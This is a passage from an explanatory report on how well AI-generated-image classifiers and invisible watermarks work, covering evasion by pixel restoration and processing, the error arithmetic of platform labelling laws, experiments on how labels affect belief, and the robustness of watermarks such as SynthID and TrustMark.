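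Other controls address the objection that pasting pixels back creates a misleading new kind of image. Accuracy stayed between 53% and 62% with seven ways of blending the edge of the edit, so a visible seam doesn't explain the misses. The classifiers were also less sensitive to other kinds of change. Hive was still at least 88% accurate after blurring, JPEG compression or an added spot of light. Sightengine was less robust, but even its 70% accuracy after blurring was well above its 55.5% on restored images.

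People can produce images like the restored ones without trying to hide anything, because Photoshop's Generative Fill automatically preserves the original surroundings. On its output, Corvi2023 was 58.1% accurate and B-Free 82.9%, close to their results on the restored images. With the newer editors SDXL and FLUX.1, restoring the surroundings also reduced Hive's accuracy, from 87–90% to about 56%.

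Retraining helped less against restored images than it had against matched spectra. After training on restored images, the best of four standard networks reached 75.3% accuracy on them. Further training of B-Free on an equal mix of ordinary and restored edits raised its accuracy on the restored ones only from 81.1% to 83.6%. People also found restored edits harder to recognise. In a test, 153 participants recognised 56.2% of them, compared with 63.8% of ordinary edits, and wrongly called 28.4% of real photographs edited.

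### What this means for fully generated images

The miss rates of 80% to 90% in the inpainting experiment are for partly edited photographs. They don't apply to images generated from scratch, because those have no original pixels to restore and, if the generator uses an autoencoder, the autoencoder's traces cover the whole image.

The experiment also can't show how well classifiers recognise generated content without an autoencoder's traces, because the restored images still have those traces inside the edited region. B-Free caught 99% of these images when the edit covered more than 40% of the picture, but it may have recognised the content, the traces or both. RePaint's edits come closer to a test because they never pass through an autoencoder. Corvi2023 missed 90% of them, but that result covers only one older classifier and one unusual editor.

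How much a classifier relies on the autoencoder seems to depend on its training. DDA's training images include photographs that have passed through an autoencoder, labelled as generated, so it flags such copies by design. In Nebioglu and colleagues' test, it flagged 94% of them. Pandey (2026), in *Déjà VAE*, trained small classifiers on features from DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model. Those trained on generated images flagged 15% to 25% of the autoencoder copies. Those trained on copies flagged 50% to 98%, depending on which of DINOv3's layers supplied the features. So a classifier can learn to recognise many generated images without flagging every photograph that has passed through an autoencoder.

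A classifier that relied on one autoencoder's exact traces would be very fragile. An image produced by an autoencoder barely changes when it passes through the same one again, while a photograph changes more. Pandey used this difference to look for SDXL images without any training. With the matching autoencoder, the method caught all of them at a false alarm rate of 5%, but with a version whose weights differed slightly, it caught only 7%. Trained classifiers can detect images without such an exact match. One trained only on photographs and copies from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder caught 78% to 94% of images from DALL·E 2, which has no autoencoder, depending on how Pandey prepared the photographs for comparison.

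*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection of 1.43 million photographs and images from 42 generators, gives further reason to doubt that frequency traces explain everything. Two of the generators, Kandinsky 5 and Z-Image-Turbo, use the same autoencoder as FLUX.1-dev, but classifiers recognised their images less reliably than FLUX.1-dev's. The researchers also sorted photographs and generated images together into five groups by the share of their power at high frequencies. The average AUC of 16 classifiers was between 0.778 and 0.786 in every group when each generator counted equally. Because images within a group have similar shares of high-frequency power, the classifiers must have used something else to tell photographs from generated images. They could still have used other features of the spectrum, such as peaks. Some of the 16 were also general vision-language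 models rather than specialised classifiers.

Developers are also trying to make classifiers respond to the generated parts of an image. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, start from the same pairs of photographs and copies as DDA and replace some patches of the photograph with patches from the copy. They found that when only one square of an image changed, existing classifiers also changed their scores for the patches outside it, almost as much as for those inside. A patch's score therefore reflects its surroundings as well as its own origin. To correct for this, they compare two mixtures of the same pair. If r is the average change in score for patches that switch from original to copy, and u the average change for patches that stay original, training pushes

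r − u

above zero. Subtracting u removes the part of the change that comes from the surroundings.

Wang and colleagues report an average balanced accuracy of 96.4% on eight standard benchmarks and 93.7% on three collections of web images. They also report that the method works on locally edited images without further training data. The mixed training images resemble Nebioglu and colleagues' restored images, so this training may help with small edits. But the patches labelled as generated are still autoencoder copies, so the classifier may have become better at locating an autoencoder's traces without becoming less dependent on them.

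A direct test of spectral shortcuts would take fully generated images from current generators, match their whole spectrum to that of photographs, and run classifiers such as B-Free, DDA and PROBE on them. Removing peaks changes too little of the spectrum to provide this test, and restoring pixels brings back much more than a spectrum. Nebioglu and colleagues came closer in a side experiment on edited images, in which they replaced the fine noise with artificial noise that had the statistics of camera sensor noise. Corvi2023's accuracy dropped from 94.2% to 83.3%, a much smaller loss than after restoring the pixels.

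The classifier's AUC dropped only from 0.989 to 0.974, so it still scored nearly all the edited images higher than photographs, and a lower threshold would probably have recovered much of the lost accuracy. The researchers suggest that classifiers also use patterns specific to a camera or to earlier JPEG compression, which matching noise statistics can't reproduce. Liu and colleagues' matching impaired detection far more, but they tested different classifiers on small faces from an old generator. The side experiment suggests that current classifiers may be harder to fool by matching statistics, but it doesn't provide a miss rate for fully generated images.

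### Resizing, recompression and blur

Platforms resize and recompress uploaded images, which also changes their spectra. Pandey compared SimLBR, a classifier that uses the last layer of DINOv3 and was trained on 162,000 generated images, with two classifiers trained on photographs and autoencoder copies of those photographs. Each classifier's threshold was set so that it would wrongly flag 5% of unprocessed photographs as AI-generated.

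The two copy-trained classifiers caught 88% and 78% of generated images before a mild blur, and 61% and 56% after it. SimLBR's share fell from 86% to 78%. When images were shrunk to three quarters of their size and saved as JPEGs at a quality of 75, the copy-trained classifiers lost 19 and 23 percentage points, even after Pandey adjusted their thresholds to the processed images. SimLBR caught between 87% and 92% under every combination of resizing and compression.

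Compression also led the copy-trained classifiers to flag more real photographs as AI-generated. At the original thresholds, which were meant to flag 5% of real photographs, they flagged 15% to 19% of those saved at a JPEG quality of 75. SimLBR stayed close to 5%. Retraining with resized and compressed images recovered some of the lost detections in the controlled tests but made no difference on images from the web.

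At least one classifier, PROBE, can withstand considerable image processing. Cao and colleagues blurred the images in GenImage, compressed them to a JPEG quality of 65, or resized them to between half and one and a half times their original dimensions. PROBE's balanced accuracy stayed above 90% at the strongest settings, about 9 to 12 percentage points ahead of the next best classifier. It also scored 98.4% on images collected from Facebook, 93.4% on those from Reddit and 99.0% on those from Twitter.

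But the generators in GenImage date from 2022 or earlier, and PROBE did much worse on FLUX. Its balanced accuracy there was 66.8%, which means that its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to about 66%. Small changes to a generator can also reduce accuracy. Several classifiers that performed well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 became much less accurate on a version further trained to produce more photographic images, even with identical prompts and settings. PROBE remained accurate on both.

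Scores on web images also call for some caution. Pandey found that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon are 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is, so a program could sort the collection almost perfectly by width alone. The classifiers in that study resize or crop every image first, and removing the difference in size lowered their detection rates by less than 4 percentage points. One extra round of resizing and compression lowered the rates by between 5 and 11 points.

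The hardest test is in *REALIS*. Gushchin and colleagues selected photographs and generated images with similar content and quality, then applied a random sequence of one to five kinds of processing to each image, including blur, noise, repeated compression and deliberate attacks on classifiers. They also watermarked and shrank many of the images.

On the processed images from seven open generators, the best specialised classifier had an AUC of 0.550 without retraining, barely better than guessing. RINE, whose performance had not dropped when Mandelli and colleagues removed the peaks, had an AUC of 0.973 on GenImage but 0.443 on these images, where it ranked generated images below photographs slightly more often than above them. Some general vision-language models did better than the specialised classifiers without any training for the task, reaching at most 0.622. Retraining on the new collection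 raised the best specialised classifier's AUC to 0.752. The researchers' list of evaluated classifiers includes B-Free but not DDA or PROBE.

Few uploads are processed as severely as the images in these chains, but repeated recompression, which happens whenever people save and repost an image, caused large losses even at its weakest setting. Processing also increased false alarms on photographs, particularly when neural networks did the compression. This may be because classifiers respond to traces of autoencoders, since neural compression also encodes an image and rebuilds it with a decoder, but the study didn't test that explanation.

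Classifiers miss more images from the newest generators, even when the images haven't been processed. Gushchin and colleagues retrained 14 classifiers and ran them at the default threshold of 0.5. On average, the classifiers caught 69% of the AI-generated images in the ordinary test set but 42% of those from recent proprietary generators, such as GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. The average false alarm rate was 16%.

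That average covers very different classifiers. One, DMID, had an AUC of about 0.92 on images from a version of FLUX but caught only 35% of them, because most scored below the threshold for being flagged. It flagged fewer than 1% of the photographs, so lowering the threshold could let it catch many more generated images. Another, EFFORT, already flagged more than half of the photographs.

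## What do classifier errors do to a labelling duty on a large platform?

Even a classifier much better than the ones Gushchin and colleagues retrained would wrongly label many images on a large platform. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform receives 10 million images a day, of which 500,000 (5%) are AI-generated. Its classifier misses 10% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. Each day it would correctly label 450,000 AI-generated images and wrongly label 95,000 real ones, so roughly one label in six would be wrong (a precision of about 83%).

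The table compares this with two worse cases. In one, the classifier misses 90% of all AI-generated images, as ResNet18 did after frequency matching. In the other, people alter only a tenth of the AI-generated images to evade the classifier. It misses 90% of the altered images and 10% of the others.

| Case (invented numbers) | AI-generated, labelled | AI-generated, missed | Real, wrongly labelled | Precision | Accuracy |
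|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% missed | 450,000 | 50,000 | 95,000 | 83% | 98.55% |
| 90% missed | 50,000 | 450,000 | 95,000 | 34% | 94.55% |
| A tenth altered to evade | 410,000 | 90,000 | 95,000 | 81% | 98.15% |

A platform would probably notice if its classifier missed 90% of AI-generated images. In this example, where 5% of images are AI-generated, two in three of the classifier's labels would also be wrong. The platform would make fewer mistakes by labelling nothing, which would be correct for 95% of images.

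Evasion by a minority is much harder to notice. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points, and could fall by at most 0.5, because the altered images make up just 0.5% of uploads. But they now account for half of the AI-generated images that the classifier misses. A regulator who looked only at accuracy or precision would see almost no change, even though nine in ten of the altered images appeared without a label. These figures also count every image equally, whether ten people see it or ten million.

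Small changes in the false alarm rate matter far more than equally small changes in the miss rate, because there are 19 real images for every AI-generated one. One more percentage point of misses costs 5,000 correct labels a day, while one more point of false alarms adds 95,000 wrong ones. If p is the AI-generated share of uploads, m the miss rate and a the false alarm rate, wrong labels outnumber correct ones when

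a(1 − p) > (1 − m)p

If 5% of images are AI-generated and the classifier misses 10% of those, wrong labels outnumber right ones once the false alarm rate passes 4.7%. Pandey mainly compared classifiers at a false alarm rate of 5%, which would mean 475,000 wrong labels a day on this platform. If the platform's classifier had the same average error rates as Gushchin and colleagues' retrained classifiers had on ordinary test images, fewer than one label in five would be right.

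### Three groups of uploaders

What a label can achieve depends on who uploaded the image. Many people who post AI-generated pictures have nothing to hide, but forget to declare them or don't know how. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) quotes a focus group participant who had tried Instagram's disclosure option and couldn't see that it made any difference. A screenshot may have removed the metadata from such images, but nobody has altered the pixels to avoid detection. In the example with some evasion, 405,000 of the 450,000 unaltered AI-generated images get a label. The label tells viewers how the picture was made, and the uploader has little reason to object.

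Other people upload real photographs with ordinary edits that cause classifier errors. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) describes a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. NewsGuard asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary background details in 15 news photographs from the US–Iran war, then ran the results through five detection services. Hive and Sightengine each flagged 27% of the retouched photographs, ZeroGPT 80%, AI or Not 87% and ScamAI 93%.

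Whether flagging a real photograph edited with AI counts as a false alarm depends on the rule. ScamAI's co-founder told NewsGuard that the service treats any AI filter as manipulation, whereas Indian law excludes routine edits that don't materially change the meaning. A plain "AI-generated" label on such a photograph may make viewers think the event never happened. Meta had to reword its labels after photographers complained. According to Engadget's *Pinterest will now tell you when you're looking at AI-generated content*, even minimal use of Photoshop's generative fill had triggered a label.

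But some retouching distorts events. Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026) describes a widely shared picture of a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from a jet. The pilot appears to have four fingers on each hand, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a SynthID watermark in the image. A useful label would tell viewers that AI had enhanced a photograph of a real event, but a single "AI-generated" score can't distinguish such a photograph from an invented scene.

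People who evade the classifier on purpose may have the strongest reasons to mislead. In the example, the platform labels only 5,000 of their 50,000 images. The duty forces them to make some effort, but viewers get no warning about the other 45,000. The duty could even help the evaders if people come to assume that an unlabelled image is real.

### How labels change what people believe

Labels make people somewhat less likely to believe a misleading AI-generated image. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments from late 2023, in which 7,579 Americans each saw a post containing such an image, with or without a label. Labels lowered average belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in one and 0.25 in the other. A change of that size would move a typical viewer from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 40th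 percentile.

The label's wording made some difference. In the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label describing the image as AI-generated and potentially misleading lowered belief by 0.34. A label that only identified the image as AI-generated had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post.

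Every image in that study was misleading, so it couldn't show whether labels help people tell true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues tested this in April 2025 with 1,354 people in the US and the EU. Each participant judged 24 posts, half with AI-generated images and half with human-made ones, and half of the claims in each set were true. Participants believed 17.9% of the false claims when the AI-generated image was unlabelled and 15.1% when it was labelled.

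The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. Participants seem to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true. On a standard measure where 0 means no ability to tell true claims from false ones, they scored 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without. That difference is small and only just statistically significant.

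One group in the survey saw deliberately faulty labelling, which was wrong for a third of the images. They still relied on the labels, so they were more likely than the group with correct labels to believe false claims shown with AI-generated images. They also had trouble noticing the faults. Afterwards, 72% of them thought they had seen AI-generated images without a label, but so did 67% of the group whose labels were all correct. A platform therefore can't count on its users to notice when its classifier starts to fail.

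Other experiments had conflicting results on whether labels affect belief in the content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 participants, in which labels reduced belief in political news posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images changed people's views of how the images were made, but not of whether they were true. The labels changed those views whether or not AI had made the images, which suggests that viewers tend to accept a classifier's false alarms.

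The design of the label may explain some of the disagreement. The Dais' *Human or AI*, a Canadian experiment with an imitation Facebook feed, found that small labels had no meaningful effect on trust or sharing and that full-screen labels worked best. But even a label that people notice and believe may not make a message less persuasive. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,601 Americans, using text. Although 92% believed the labels about who had written the messages, the messages persuaded them just as much.

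### Do unlabelled images gain credibility?

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan measured how labels on some images affect people's judgments of the images around them. In April 2025, they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with news photographs. A control group saw no labels, and everyone else saw labels on three of the six AI images. Participants then judged whether the events shown had really happened.

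The "AI-generated" and "misleading" labels each lowered the perceived authenticity of the images that carried them by about 0.27 standard deviations. They also raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled images by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much. This increase was clearest for real photographs, which it is sensible to trust more when labels are accurate. The increase for unlabelled AI images was about half as large and could have been due to chance, but the study was too small to establish that the two increases differed.

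*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that unlabelled content seemed more authentic when other content carried labels. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect, and attributes this to two opposing reactions. Labels on some AI-generated images suggested to people that later unlabelled ones were authentic, but also made people more suspicious in general.

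A rough calculation shows when the gain in credibility for missed images would outweigh the benefit of labelling the others. Assume that every labelled AI-generated image loses 0.27 standard deviations of credibility and every missed one gains 0.057. The average credibility of AI-generated images then falls as long as

0.27(1 − m) > 0.057m

The benefit of labelling is larger than the side effect when the classifier's miss rate is below about 83%. At a miss rate of 10%, the benefit is more than 40 times the side effect. But for images that people have altered to evade the classifier, with a miss rate of 90%, the side effect is larger. On average, those images would be about 0.02 standard deviations more credible than if the platform labelled nothing.

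The calculation probably overstates the problem. Labels appeared on a quarter of the posts in the experiment, but would appear on only about one in 18 images in the first case above, and rarer labels may have less influence on how people see other images. The true gain for unlabelled AI images may also be smaller than 0.057, or zero.

### Real photographs that classifiers flagged

NewsGuard also ran the 15 war photographs through the five services before editing them. ScamAI wrongly flagged six as AI-generated, ZeroGPT three and AI or Not one, while Hive and Sightengine flagged none. The average false alarm rate was 13%. Flagging none of 15 photographs is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, since a service with a rate of 18% would still have about a 5% chance of doing so. Services that raised fewer false alarms tended to miss more AI-altered images. Sightengine caught only five of the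 15 versions that NewsGuard had altered with AI to change the photographs' meaning, while AI or Not caught all of them.

ZeroGPT's chief executive blamed compression, resizing, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting, which are common in pictures from war zones. Pandey's experiments support this for blur. When the training data lacked deliberately blurred real photographs, the classifier wrongly flagged 13% to 40% of degraded photographs; including them limited false alarms. A platform whose classifier wrongly flags 1% of sharp holiday pictures may therefore wrongly flag a far larger share of the blurred, recompressed images that witnesses send from a disaster.

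False alarms have already led people to deny real events. 404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* describes how a free detector classified a photograph as AI-generated in 2023. Israel had published the photograph, saying it showed the burnt body of a baby killed in Hamas's attack. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, found no sign of AI in it. When 404 Media gave the detector a picture of the same body from another angle, it classified that picture as real.

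During the 2026 war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video from a café to counter rumours of his death. According to NewsGuard, Hive's detector gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, apparently because a filter or light edit had blurred the background. Social media users cited the result as proof that he had been killed. The mistake reached them only because somebody ran the detector and spread the result. A platform that labels automatically would show the same mistake to everyone who saw the post.

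People also fake evidence that an image is AI-generated. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes an X user who dismissed real photographs of a strike in Tehran as AI-generated, using heatmaps that appear to be fabricated. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later. Another account misapplied forensic tools to a screenshot of a *New York Times* photograph, and its posts drew more than 600,000 views. Both cases show how much damage a technical-looking verdict can do, although neither was a classifier error. People would probably give a platform's label more authority than an anonymous heatmap.

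Artists face a more routine harm. Pinterest labels images as "AI modified" using metadata and its own classifiers, says these systems "aren't perfect" and allows appeals. 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation* quotes an illustrator who sells hand-drawn work and repeatedly appealed against the label. Pinterest removed it after 24 to 48 hours each time, but then labelled new pictures. Another artist reported labels on work 10 to 13 years old. These accounts don't show how common the errors are, or whether metadata or a classifier caused them.

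News organisations could lose readers too. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a matching AI-generated image. Demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality were about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI-generated, even when it was a real photograph. Participants formed these beliefs themselves, so some of the gap may come from people who already distrusted the outlet.

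Appeals can correct wrong labels, but they take a lot of work at this scale. If one in ten of the 95,000 wrong labels led to an appeal, and each review took three minutes, the platform would need 475 hours of review a day. It would also have to review appeals against correct labels.

### When an imperfect label is still worth having

There is still a good argument for labelling despite these errors. In the first case above, the classifier labels nine in ten AI-generated images and reduces their share among unlabelled images from 5% to 0.5%, so viewers would be right to trust unlabelled images a little more. Most people also seem to want labels. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 76% of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms. A few focus group participants, after discussing the errors, still thought imperfect labels were better than nothing and would remind people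 that AI-generated images exist.

The argument depends first on a low false alarm rate. In the example, a rate just under 4.7% would make only just over half of the labels correct, which is hard to justify to people whose photographs are wrongly labelled. Even at 1%, the platform needs a quick way to correct mistakes, because removing a wrong label from a news photograph two days later is too late to prevent the damage.

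The classifier also has to keep catching most AI-generated images as generators change. If it misses 90% of them, AI-generated images still make up 4.6% of the unlabelled images, compared with 5% when the platform labels nothing. Viewers can then infer almost nothing from a missing label, but some may still be reassured by it.

Viewers need to notice the label and understand that it describes how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. The experiments suggest that many people don't make this distinction. Wording such as China's "suspected" might help with uncertain cases, but none of them tested it.

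The value of an imperfect label also depends on whether the law is meant to inform viewers or to stop deliberate deception. If someone posts the flooded high street as a joke and forgets to say that AI made it, a classifier that catches nine in ten such pictures gives viewers useful information. But someone who forges the same picture to keep voters at home on election day has a strong reason to disguise it from the classifier, and a single unlabelled copy may be enough to keep them at home.

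## Can watermarks replace classifiers?

A watermark decoder looks for a signal that the provider put in the image. That signal doesn't weaken as generated images come to look more like photographs. For images that carry a watermark, a decoder can be far more reliable than the classifiers described so far, but it can't detect AI-generated images that were never watermarked.

### How pixels carry a hidden message

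The message is a string of bits (zeros and ones). To keep it invisible, the encoder spreads each bit over many pixels and changes each pixel only slightly.

A scheme much simpler than those in use shows why a decoder can still read the message. The pixels of a 256 × 256 greyscale image are divided at random into 100 groups of about 655, one for each bit. A secret pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel. The encoder writes a 1 by adding the pattern to the group and a 0 by subtracting it. Either way, each pixel becomes one brightness level lighter or darker on a scale from 0 to 255.

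To read the bit, the decoder subtracts the image's average brightness, multiplies each pixel in the group by the pattern's value at that pixel, and adds up the results. The watermark contributes +655 for a 1 and −655 for a 0. The scene contributes a random amount, because its light and dark pixels coincide with plus and minus signs about equally often. If brightness typically varies by 20 levels, this amount is around 20 × √655, or 512, and the total has the correct sign about 90% of the time.

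Changing each pixel by two levels instead of one would raise this to 99.5%, but people might notice the change. Keeping the change at one level but writing only 32 bits would raise it to 98.8%. *SynthID-Image* describes the same trade-off between robustness, image quality and the size of the message, which it calls the payload.

In current systems, two neural networks learn the pattern together. The encoder f takes an image x and a message c and returns a marked image, and the decoder g tries to recover the message. Training minimises the average of

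ℓ(g(τ(f(x, c))), c), subject to d(x, f(x, c)) ≤ ε

Here ℓ is the penalty for wrong bits, τ is a randomly chosen alteration such as compression, d measures how visible the watermark is, and ε is the highest visibility the developers will accept. Because the decoder receives each training image only after the alteration, the encoder learns to put the signal where it is likely to survive.

TrustMark, a method whose code Adobe has published, hides 100 bits in a 256 × 256 pixel image. For a larger image, the software computes the watermark at that size and enlarges it to fit. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google supplies to partners, hides 136 bits in a 512 × 512 pixel image. It also has a separate output for whether the image contains a watermark.

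Logos, pixel art and nearly uniform pictures have little detail in which to hide a watermark. Google's researchers suggest leaving some of them unmarked, so even a provider that watermarks its images may deliberately skip some.

The researchers tested how visible the watermarks were by asking people to look for flaws in 1,000 generated images, with and without a watermark. They collected 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. TrustMark did poorly, although it had scored well on automated measures of image quality.

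### Marking during or after generation

TrustMark, like SynthID, adds its watermark to the finished image. Google chose this approach for SynthID because it runs many generators and replaces them often. One decoder can read the watermarks from all of them, and the payload can record which generator made the image. The disadvantages are that watermarking slightly changes every image and adds a short delay after generation.

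Other methods build the mark into the generator. For example, a provider can hide a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. The decoder runs the generation process backwards to estimate that noise, which takes far more computing than reading a mark from the pixels. Stable Signature, an open method in a collection published by Meta, stores the watermark in the generator's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

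Some of these methods don't reduce the quality of individual images, but they may make a generator's output less varied, which is very hard to test for. Each also depends on the details of one generator, so a provider that replaced its generator might have to maintain another decoder.

The compute needed to decode a watermark matters to platforms because a provider marks an image once, but every platform that receives a copy may want to check it. *SynthID-Image* predicts that decoders will run orders of magnitude more often than encoders, and suggests trying a fast, less robust decoder before a slower one.

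### How often does an unmarked image match by chance?

Suppose that a provider writes the same 100-bit key into all its images. The decoder reads 100 bits from a file and reports a watermark if at least 75 of them match the key. If the bits it reads from an unmarked image behave like fair coin tosses, the chance of a false alarm is

P = Σₖ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷

where k runs from 75 to 100 and C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. That is about 3 in 10 million.

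A marked image can lose a lot of its signal and still pass. The table shows the chance that at least 75 bits match at different levels of damage, assuming that bit errors are independent.

| Chance that each bit matches | Chance of at least 75 matches |
|---|---|
| 50% (no watermark) | 0.00003% |
| 60% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 16% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 99.9996% |

On the invented platform with 9.5 million real images a day, this test would raise about three false alarms a day, compared with 95,000 for the classifier with a false alarm rate of 1%. Raising the threshold to 80 matches would reduce that to about one every six months. But if damage had lowered the accuracy of each bit to 80%, the higher threshold would also reduce the share of marked images the decoder catches from 91% to 56%.

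Nobody can calculate a classifier's false alarm rate in this way. The rate depends on how many real photographs happen to resemble the generated images in the training data, so researchers have to measure it by testing. It can also change with the kind of photograph, as Pandey found with degraded ones. A watermark's key is chosen at random, so it is unrelated to blur, unusual lighting or anything else in a photograph.

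The coin-toss assumption can fail because a provider draws a key once and then compares billions of images with it. If someone drew a new key at random for each test, each decoded bit would have an even chance of matching it, whatever the decoder does. With a fixed key, if the decoder tends to read similar bits from many unmarked images, such as pictures with plain white backgrounds, those images will match or fail together. Most keys would cause no trouble, but an unlucky one could raise false alarms for the whole group. If unmarked images matched each bit of a particular key 55% of the time instead of 50%, the false alarm rate would be a hundred times higher, about 3 in 100,000.

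*SynthID-Image* cites evidence that decoded bits usually don't behave like fair coins, and warns that false alarm rates calculated on that basis can mislead. Its alternative is to measure. The researchers run the decoder on n unmarked images, count how many score at least as high as the image in question, and compute

p = (1 + count) / (n + 1)

If an unmarked image is drawn from the same population as those n images, the chance that its p is at or below some small value α is at most α. The smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so supporting a rate of 3 in 10 million would take more than 3 million unmarked images. These images must also resemble the ones the decoder will be used on. A decoder is a neural network too, and a rate measured on sharp photographs might not hold for heavily processed ones. Operators can add new images to the comparison set without retraining the decoder, and can allow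 it to return no result in doubtful cases.

Using more keys also makes false matches more likely. If a provider gave each of a million users a different random key and accepted a match with any key, about one unmarked image in four would pass the 75-bit test by chance. A provider that wants to trace images to users therefore needs a stricter test or, as in SynthID, a separate check for whether the image has a watermark.

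### What survives ordinary use

Google's researchers watermarked 10,000 photographs with each of several methods and applied 30 common alterations, first at random strengths and then at full strength. They set each method's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 0.1% of unmarked images, averaged over the full-strength alterations. This setting was for comparing methods, and Google's services may use a different one. A 0.1% rate would mean 9,500 false alarms a day on the invented platform.

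The table gives the share of watermarks detected. Quality alterations include compression, and spatial ones include cropping and rotation. Watermark Anything, an open method from Meta, embeds only 32 bits and can mark separate parts of an image.

| Alteration | SynthID-O | TrustMark | Watermark Anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, apart from resizing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality, random strength | 99.99% | 100% | 99.97% |
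| Quality, full strength | 99.99% | 99.99% | 99.4% |
| Spatial, random strength | 99.98% | 41% | 84% |
| Spatial, full strength | 99.97% | 26% | 76% |
| Combinations, random strength | 99.96% | 64–66% | 96% |
| Combinations, full strength | 98.1% | 21–22% | 56% |

All three watermarks survived changes in quality almost perfectly. This is a substantial advantage over classifiers, because platforms compress nearly every upload and compression was one of the changes that most harmed classifiers' performance. Resizing also caused the watermarks little trouble. In a further test on photographs at their original sizes, SynthID-O still detected more than 97% on average across all the alterations at full strength.

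The methods differed in how well they withstood spatial changes. In the simple scheme above, shifting the picture by a single pixel would misalign it with the secret pattern, and the decoder would read random bits. Cropping also discards part of the signal. If someone kept a third of the pixels, the accuracy of each bit would fall from 90% to 77% even if the remaining piece were perfectly aligned, and the 75-bit test would detect only about seven in ten such images. Developers can reduce the alignment problem by training on shifted and rotated images. Meta's collection also includes Sync Seal, a method for reversing geometric changes.

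SynthID-O's results come from its own developers, who tested it on a list of alterations they compiled while building the system. The other methods were at some disadvantage because their developers had prepared for different lists. The paper reports results for groups of alterations, without separate figures for cropping or JPEG compression.

An outside test of a different watermark had a much worse result. In July 2026, Meta released a preview of a tool for detecting Content Seal, the watermark in every picture from its generator Muse Image. Vyas and Davis (2026) report in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own* that the news agency Reuters tested the tool on 40 of these pictures. It verified all the originals but failed to verify 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size.

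With only 40 images, the true miss rate for such crops could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Meta's website had said that the tool could identify cropped images. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

This kind of cropping is ordinary. Someone who wants to show only the stranded cars in the flooded high street might cut away more than half the picture without thinking about watermarks. Although Google's figures show that a watermark can survive a wide range of spatial changes, Reuters' test shows that a deployed one may not. A law that relies on watermarks would need to require a separate test of each system, using the same alterations for all.

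### Deliberate removal and forgery

Besides random matches and accidental damage, watermarks are also vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Researchers have removed invisible watermarks from marked images and forged watermarks onto real images.

If someone removes the watermark from an AI-generated image, the decoder finds nothing, just as it finds nothing in a photograph. Forgery can do more damage, because a forged mark could make a genuine photograph of an atrocity appear AI-generated. The false alarm rate of 3 in 10 million calculated above covers only accidental matches, so it offers no protection against deliberate forgery.

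One defence is to make the watermark depend on the image, so that a mark copied to another image doesn't fit. Google's researchers train SynthID with this aim. *A Content-dependent Watermark for Safeguarding Image Attribution* (2025) proposes adding a cryptographic check of where the mark came from.

A provider can also keep a compact description, or fingerprint, of every image it generates, and accept a watermark only if the image also matches a stored fingerprint. A forger would then have to defeat both tests. But storing fingerprints is expensive, and chance matches become more common as the collection grows, so a provider may have to delete old fingerprints.

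*SynthID-Image* says that perfect security is impossible and that the goal is to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. The watermark's developers can update the decoder when they discover a new attack, much as a platform can retrain a classifier. But they can't re-mark images that people have already downloaded, so a weakness in an old version of the watermark lasts as long as images with that version circulate.

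*SynthID-Image* doesn't mention frequency matching among its alterations or attacks, so the survival figures above don't show how matching affects a watermark. It may do less damage to a watermark than to a classifier, because a watermark decoder doesn't use the statistical difference that matching removes. In the simple scheme, moderately strengthening or weakening a band of frequencies would affect the watermark and the scene together and leave most of the pattern's plus and minus signs intact. But the method of Liu and colleagues also changes pixels in other ways, so only a measurement could show how many watermarks survive it.

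### Public or secret decoders

People can benefit from a watermark only if they can check for it, but wider access to the decoder makes the watermark easier to attack. *SynthID-Image* describes three arrangements, in which a company keeps the encoder and decoder to itself, offers them as a service, or publishes them. Publishing them gives attackers the most information, and the paper warns that the watermark then becomes particularly easy to remove. A company that offers a service keeps the decoder secret and can limit how many images each user checks.

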